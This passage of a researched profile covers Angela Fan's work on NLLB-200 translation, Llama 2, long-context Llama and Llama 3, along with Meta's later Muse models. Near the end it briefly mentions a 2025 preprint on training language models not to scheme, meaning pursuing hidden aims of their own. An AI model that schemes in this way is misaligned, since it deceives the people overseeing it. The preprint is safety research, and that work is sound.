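$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\frac{1}{2k}\left(\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\cos(x,z)+\sum_{v\in N_k(y)}\cos(y,v)\right)}$$

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and N_k(x) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of x, with k = 4. The team found that a cutoff of 1.06 worked best for most languages. With that cutoff, they would keep a pair with a cosine of 0.80 whose neighbours average 0.70, since it scores 1.14. They would reject a pair with a cosine of 0.85 whose neighbours average 0.84, since it scores only 1.01 because many other sentences match almost as well.

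The translation model, NLLB-200, is a mixture of experts. A quarter of its feed-forward layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a learned gate sends each word piece to two of them. The model therefore uses only a fraction of its 54.5 billion parameters at a time. M2M-100 had assigned languages to layers by a fixed rule, but in NLLB-200 the grouping emerged during training. In the last decoder layers, related languages such as the Arabic dialects mostly used the same experts.

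A model this large easily memorizes the few sentences it has for a small language. To prevent this, the researchers randomly blanked out experts' outputs during training and introduced the language pairs most prone to this late in the process. They measured the effect in chrF++, which counts matching sequences of letters as well as words. The score for translation from English into very low-resource languages rose from 39.0 to 41.2, but the score into high-resource languages fell from 54.3 to 52.9.

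For the human evaluation, raters scored how well a translation preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5, with 3 as acceptable. Every rater also scored a shared set of sentences, which made it possible to correct for strict or lenient raters. The average over 55 translation directions was 4.26, and 38 of them scored above 4. Across directions and models, spBLEU correlated with these ratings at 0.71, which is good enough for rough comparisons but not fine ones.

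The team also used word lists for all 200 languages to check for added toxicity, meaning insults and obscenities that appear in a translation but not in the source. These errors came largely from mismatched sentence pairs in the training data. In a trial on ten translation directions, a filter that included this check removed about 30% of the pairs. Translation quality improved by 5%, and added toxicity also fell by 5%.

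A much smaller model trained only on Arabic varieties, English and French beat NLLB-200 at translating into Arabic dialects, scoring 32.0 spBLEU to NLLB-200's 29.5 from English and 31.8 to 21.1 from French. NLLB-200 also made the dialects more alike than they are. Its tendency to drift towards a larger related language is a serious flaw in a tool meant to support small languages.

### Where the 44% comes from

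Both accounts of No Language Left Behind claim a 44% improvement over the previous state of the art. The figure compares the spBLEU scores of NLLB-200 and DeltaLM, an earlier multilingual model, on FLORES-101.

| | Into English | Out of English | Between other languages | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaLM | 33.2 | 26.6 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| NLLB-200 | 41.2 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| Improvement | 24% | 28% | 45% | 44% |

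The model improved by seven or eight BLEU points everywhere. This amounts to a 44% increase because about 98% of the translation directions don't involve English, and their starting scores were low. A 44% higher BLEU score does not mean that 44% more sentences are right. The comparison covers only 101 languages and includes none of those that the project newly added to the benchmark.

NLLB-200 clearly improved on earlier models, but no single percentage describes the improvement well, because its size also depends on which model is used for comparison. On 87 shared languages, NLLB-200 scored 25.5, which is 37% higher than a model called Deepnet (18.6) and 88% higher than Fan's own M2M-100 (13.6).

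### Six thousand good sentences

M2M-100 and NLLB-200 relied on huge amounts of imperfect text. In *Small Data, Big Impact*, Maillard, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked how much a small amount of good text could help. Fan was the seventh of eight authors. Professionals translated 6,193 sentences from English Wikipedia into low-resource languages, producing 39 datasets, three of which are versions of others in a different script. The authors suggest that a fairly small group of volunteers could produce a dataset this size in a week.

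Twelve of the languages already had some public parallel text, about 12,000 sentences on average. Adding 1,000 of the new sentences raised the chrF++ score for translation out of English from 12.9 to 19.0. When all 6,000 were used, removing the older text lowered the score by less than a point. For the other 27 languages, which had almost no existing parallel text, going from 1,000 new sentences to the full set raised the average from 12.6 to 22.9, a big gain, though the translations were still poor.

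The scores became respectable when models were trained on related languages together. A model for six small languages of Italy, including Friulian and Sicilian, was also trained on Italian, Spanish and Catalan. The new sentences raised its average score for translating out of English from 31.8 to 45.8. With back-translation added, the gain was smaller, from 40.7 to 49.1.

Some of this gain probably came from the new sentences' similarity to the test. They came from Wikipedia and followed the spelling and dialect conventions of FLORES-200, the extended benchmark used for scoring, whereas much of the older text was film subtitles and software messages. The experiment can't separate the effect of better translation from that of more suitable subject matter, so the benefit could be smaller for other uses, such as translating a conversation in Friulian. Maillard and colleagues warn that sentences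 from English Wikipedia are unlikely to cover other cultures well.

The paper won an award for linguistic diversity at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The Open Language Data Initiative now maintains the dataset.

### Use since then

Meta released NLLB-200 free for non-commercial use, along with smaller versions that need far less computing. The smallest, with about 600 million parameters, trails the full model by 3.7 chrF++ points on average. Four months after the launch, NLLB-200 was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia editors, with 3.8% of published translations, according to Wikimedia figures that Costa-jussà and colleagues cite. Editors deleted 0.13% of the articles they had translated with it, the lowest share for any engine, partly because they correct the machine's draft before publishing it.

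General-purpose language models now also translate, so the main advantages of a dedicated model like NLLB-200 are its lower cost and its coverage of small languages. The 600-million-parameter version is still a component of other systems, such as the virtual-reality language-learning platform in *AI-based services for inclusive language learning in immersive XR environments*.

Two hundred languages are also a small part of the world's 7,000 or more. *NSL-MT* (2025) puts the practical limit on data for most of the rest at about 15,000 sentence pairs. It proposes getting more from such small collections by using native speakers' knowledge of grammar to construct examples of bad translations.

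## What did she do on Llama, and what is documented about OpenAI?

Fan's name is on three papers about Llama, some of which reveal more about her work than others. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and context is the longest text a model can take in at once.

| | Llama 2 | Long-context Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper posted | July 2023 | September 2023 | July 2024 |
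| Largest model (parameters) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 2 trillion | 400 billion more | 15.6 trillion |
| Context (tokens) | 4,096 | up to 32,768 | up to 128,000 |
| Fan's credit | one of six technical and management leaders | 16th of 21 authors, role not given | one of over 230 core contributors |

### Llama 2

Fan did not co-author the first Llama paper, though Armand Joulin and Edouard Grave, who had worked with her on smaller models, did. Her documented work on Llama begins with Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) sorts its 68 authors into four groups and lists Fan under "Technical and Management Leadership" with Sergey Edunov, Melanie Kambadur, Sharan Narang, Aurelien Rodriguez and Robert Stojnic. These six and Thomas Scialom, one of the science and engineering leaders, are the last seven names on the author list, so their position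 there reflects seniority.

The statement doesn't specify what each of the six did. "Technical and management" could mean setting the research direction, running a team, or both, whereas the statement for No Language Left Behind listed Fan as responsible for the direction of the whole project. The paper lists its authors under GenAI, a Meta group separate from FAIR.

Training the 70-billion-parameter model took 1.7 million GPU-hours, enough to occupy 2,000 GPUs for about five weeks. Its layers use SwiGLU, the descendant of the gated linear unit. After this first stage, called pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Given the question "How do I descale a kettle?", it might continue with more questions, as on a forum page. The team turned it into a chatbot in four steps:

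1. They trained it further on sample prompts with good answers.
2. People compared pairs of answers, and the team trained reward models to predict which one they would prefer. One model scored helpfulness and another scored safety.
3. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team trained it on the one with the highest score. This is rejection sampling.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the chatbot in small steps towards higher-scoring answers.

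The team kept collecting new comparisons as the chatbot improved, because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it has learned from.

Before chat training, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It was far behind GPT-3.5 on writing code (29.9 to 48.1), and GPT-4 was well ahead on both tests. Touvron and colleagues had tested Llama 2 only in English, even though several of the project's leaders came from the translation work. They held back a 34-billion-parameter version because they hadn't had time to test it enough for harmful behaviour.

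### Extending the context to 32,768 tokens

Llama 2's context holds 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, which is too few for many reports and most books. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended this limit mainly by changing how the model represents position.

A Transformer compares the vector for each token with those for earlier tokens to determine how much to draw on each. Llama 2 encodes position by splitting these vectors into pairs of numbers, treating each pair as a point on a plane, and rotating it. For pair number i of a token at position m, the angle in radians is

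$$\text{angle}(m,i) = m \cdot b^{-2i/d}$$

where d is the length of the vector and b is a constant called the base frequency. The match between two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles, and it tends to weaken with distance. Even after much extra training on long texts, the original design could not reliably use anything more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back.

Xiong and colleagues raised b from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows the rotation. For a pair halfway along the vector, where 2i/d is 0.5, the old setting gives 0.01 radians per token, so two tokens 1,000 positions apart differ by 10 radians, more than one and a half full turns. With the new setting they differ by 1.4 radians, less than a quarter turn. In a test where it had to return the first sentence of a long input, the modified model kept working up to 32,768 tokens. Members of a Reddit forum for Llama users and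 another group of researchers suggested the same idea around the same time.

The team then continued training the Llama 2 models instead of training new ones from scratch. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, switching to long sequences for only the last fifth of training reduced computation by about 40%, with little loss in quality. The two larger models trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, and the two smaller ones on the full 32,768.

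On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, the largest model's score rose from 53.0 to 79.7. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, because scores on short mathematics problems also rose, from 35.2 to 41.3. A small model improved nearly as much without long documents. Its QuALITY score rose by 67% when it continued training on Llama 2's old data with the long texts removed, compared with 76% on the team's own mixture.

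For the chat version, the team needed example questions about long documents, which are expensive to collect from people. They instead had Llama 2's chatbot write questions and answers about random passages and then check its own answers. The resulting model beat a long-context version of GPT-3.5 on seven of ten tasks, but its average score was only one point higher (37.7 to 36.7). GPT-4 scored 41.7.

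Nothing in the paper identifies Fan's contribution. She was familiar with the subject, since her earlier system for writing biographies was built around a much tighter limit, but that is not evidence that she designed any part of the method.

### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* names only the "Llama Team" on its title page and lists individuals at the back. Fan is listed as a core contributor, which means she worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project, so her involvement was substantial. The list doesn't describe anyone's tasks, and her name is near the top because the order is alphabetical by first name. Other core contributors include people from earlier stages of her career, such as Mike Lewis from story generation, Emily Dinan from dialogue and Francisco Guzmán from translation.

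Llama 3 differed from Llama 2 mostly in scale. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the largest model needed about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2. The team kept the design simple and avoided the mixture of experts that NLLB-200 had used, because an ordinary network trains more stably.

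They also replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't need a reward model to score new answers during training, though the team still used one for rejection sampling.

The team used Llama 2's chatbot to help select training data for Llama 3. They described what a good web page should contain, had the chatbot judge a sample of pages, and trained a much smaller model on those judgments to score pages with less compute. Llama 3 also adopted the base frequency of 500,000 from the earlier long-context work. Its training began with a context of about 8,000 tokens, which a later stage extended to 128,000.

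Only 8% of the training text was multilingual, but that was about 1.2 trillion tokens, more than half the size of Llama 2's entire training set. The models could answer questions in at least eight languages. On mathematics problems in several languages, the largest model scored 91.6, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4o at 90.5. Fan's last big translation project covered 200 languages, but a Llama model can do much more in each of its languages than translate.

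### LlamaCon and the case for open models

The last firmly dated record of Fan as a Meta employee is from 29 April 2025, at Meta's first LlamaCon developer conference. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) lists her as a research scientist and one of three keynote speakers, with chief product officer Chris Cox and Manohar Paluri, a vice president of AI. She and Paluri demonstrated the basics of the Llama API, which lets a developer's program send text to a Llama model on Meta's computers and receive a reply.

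Until then, developers had mostly downloaded Llama's weights or used it through other companies. According to Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), developers could customize a small Llama model through the new service and then take it elsewhere. That was the main difference from a closed service, where the customer never gets the weights. Meta also announced that Llama had passed a billion downloads and argued that open models free companies from depending on one supplier.

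These are the company's arguments. Engadget does not quote Fan, and no transcript of her remarks on open models or on how Llama is built has been found. Meta's *Explore all the LlamaCon action on-demand* lists a recording of the keynote. A third-party directory lists a Meta talk called "Exploring How Llama Is Built" among its sources on her, but her opinions can't be inferred from the title alone.

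The closest Fan comes to a statement on open models is in a joint paper, where Touvron and colleagues wrote that open release of language models, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". They also argued that sharing a trained model spares others the cost and emissions of training their own. But they acknowledged that their tests could not cover every use, and asked developers to do their own safety testing before deploying the chatbot. That leaves much of the responsibility with people Meta doesn't supervise. Fan endorsed this position as one of the project's leaders, but she shared it with 67 co-authors and their employer.

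### Llama in 2026

Meta's newer models no longer use the Llama name. On 8 April 2026 the company introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica called it a "clean break" from Llama in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Unlike Llama, it was proprietary at launch. When VentureBeat asked about Llama's future, a Meta spokesperson said the current models would stay available but did not say whether there would be new ones.

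Meta resumed open releases in August, under the new name, with a 30-billion-parameter model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced downloadable weights for a model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. The model list on that page has four Muse entries and no Llama. The next release, announced in November in Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), was another Muse model. The Llama line therefore looks finished, although Meta has not plainly said so.

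### The evidence for a move to OpenAI

The evidence that Fan joined OpenAI is a single author list. dblp shows her as the twelfth of nineteen authors, some of them OpenAI staff, on a September 2025 preprint about training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue their own hidden aims.

dblp groups papers by author name, and a second Angela Fan could end up in the same entry. Even if the author is the former Llama researcher, the record gives no affiliations, and people from other organizations write papers with OpenAI staff too.

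Shared co-authors can help tell namesakes apart. Several of Fan's translation co-authors, for example, also worked on Llama. The 2025 preprint lists eighteen other authors, none of whom appears on her earlier papers in dblp. This could be because the preprint's Angela Fan is a different person, or because Fan had just changed both employer and subject.

The available biographies give little evidence about whether she moved to OpenAI. AMLD's was written before she moved from Paris to New York. LLMpeople, the directory that lists the Llama talk, still described her as a Meta research scientist when it was last reviewed in April 2026. That could be evidence against a move to OpenAI, but the directory may be out of date. It also links her to the French company Mistral AI, which none of her conference biographies mention, so its connections between people and employers need checking.

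Fan's employment at OpenAI is plausible but so far unconfirmed. No announcement from her or OpenAI has turned up, nor has a start date or job title, though these may exist. If the preprint is hers and she wrote it as an OpenAI employee, she changed jobs between the end of April 2025, when LlamaCon was held, and September. Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs around that time, which would make a departure from the Llama team unsurprising, but this is only circumstantial evidence.

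### Her views on AI safety

No statement by Fan herself on AI safety, alignment or governance has turned up either. Co-authoring the preprint does not show her personal view, because people join such projects for many reasons, including an interest in the training methods or an assignment from an employer. Nineteen authors also need not agree on how dangerous AI is or what governments should do about it.

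In 2022, Fan and Claire Gardent advised against using text generators on Wikipedia. This advice is easier to attribute to Fan because the paper had only two authors. But it concerned false statements in encyclopedia articles, and it doesn't show what she thinks about the risks of more capable systems.
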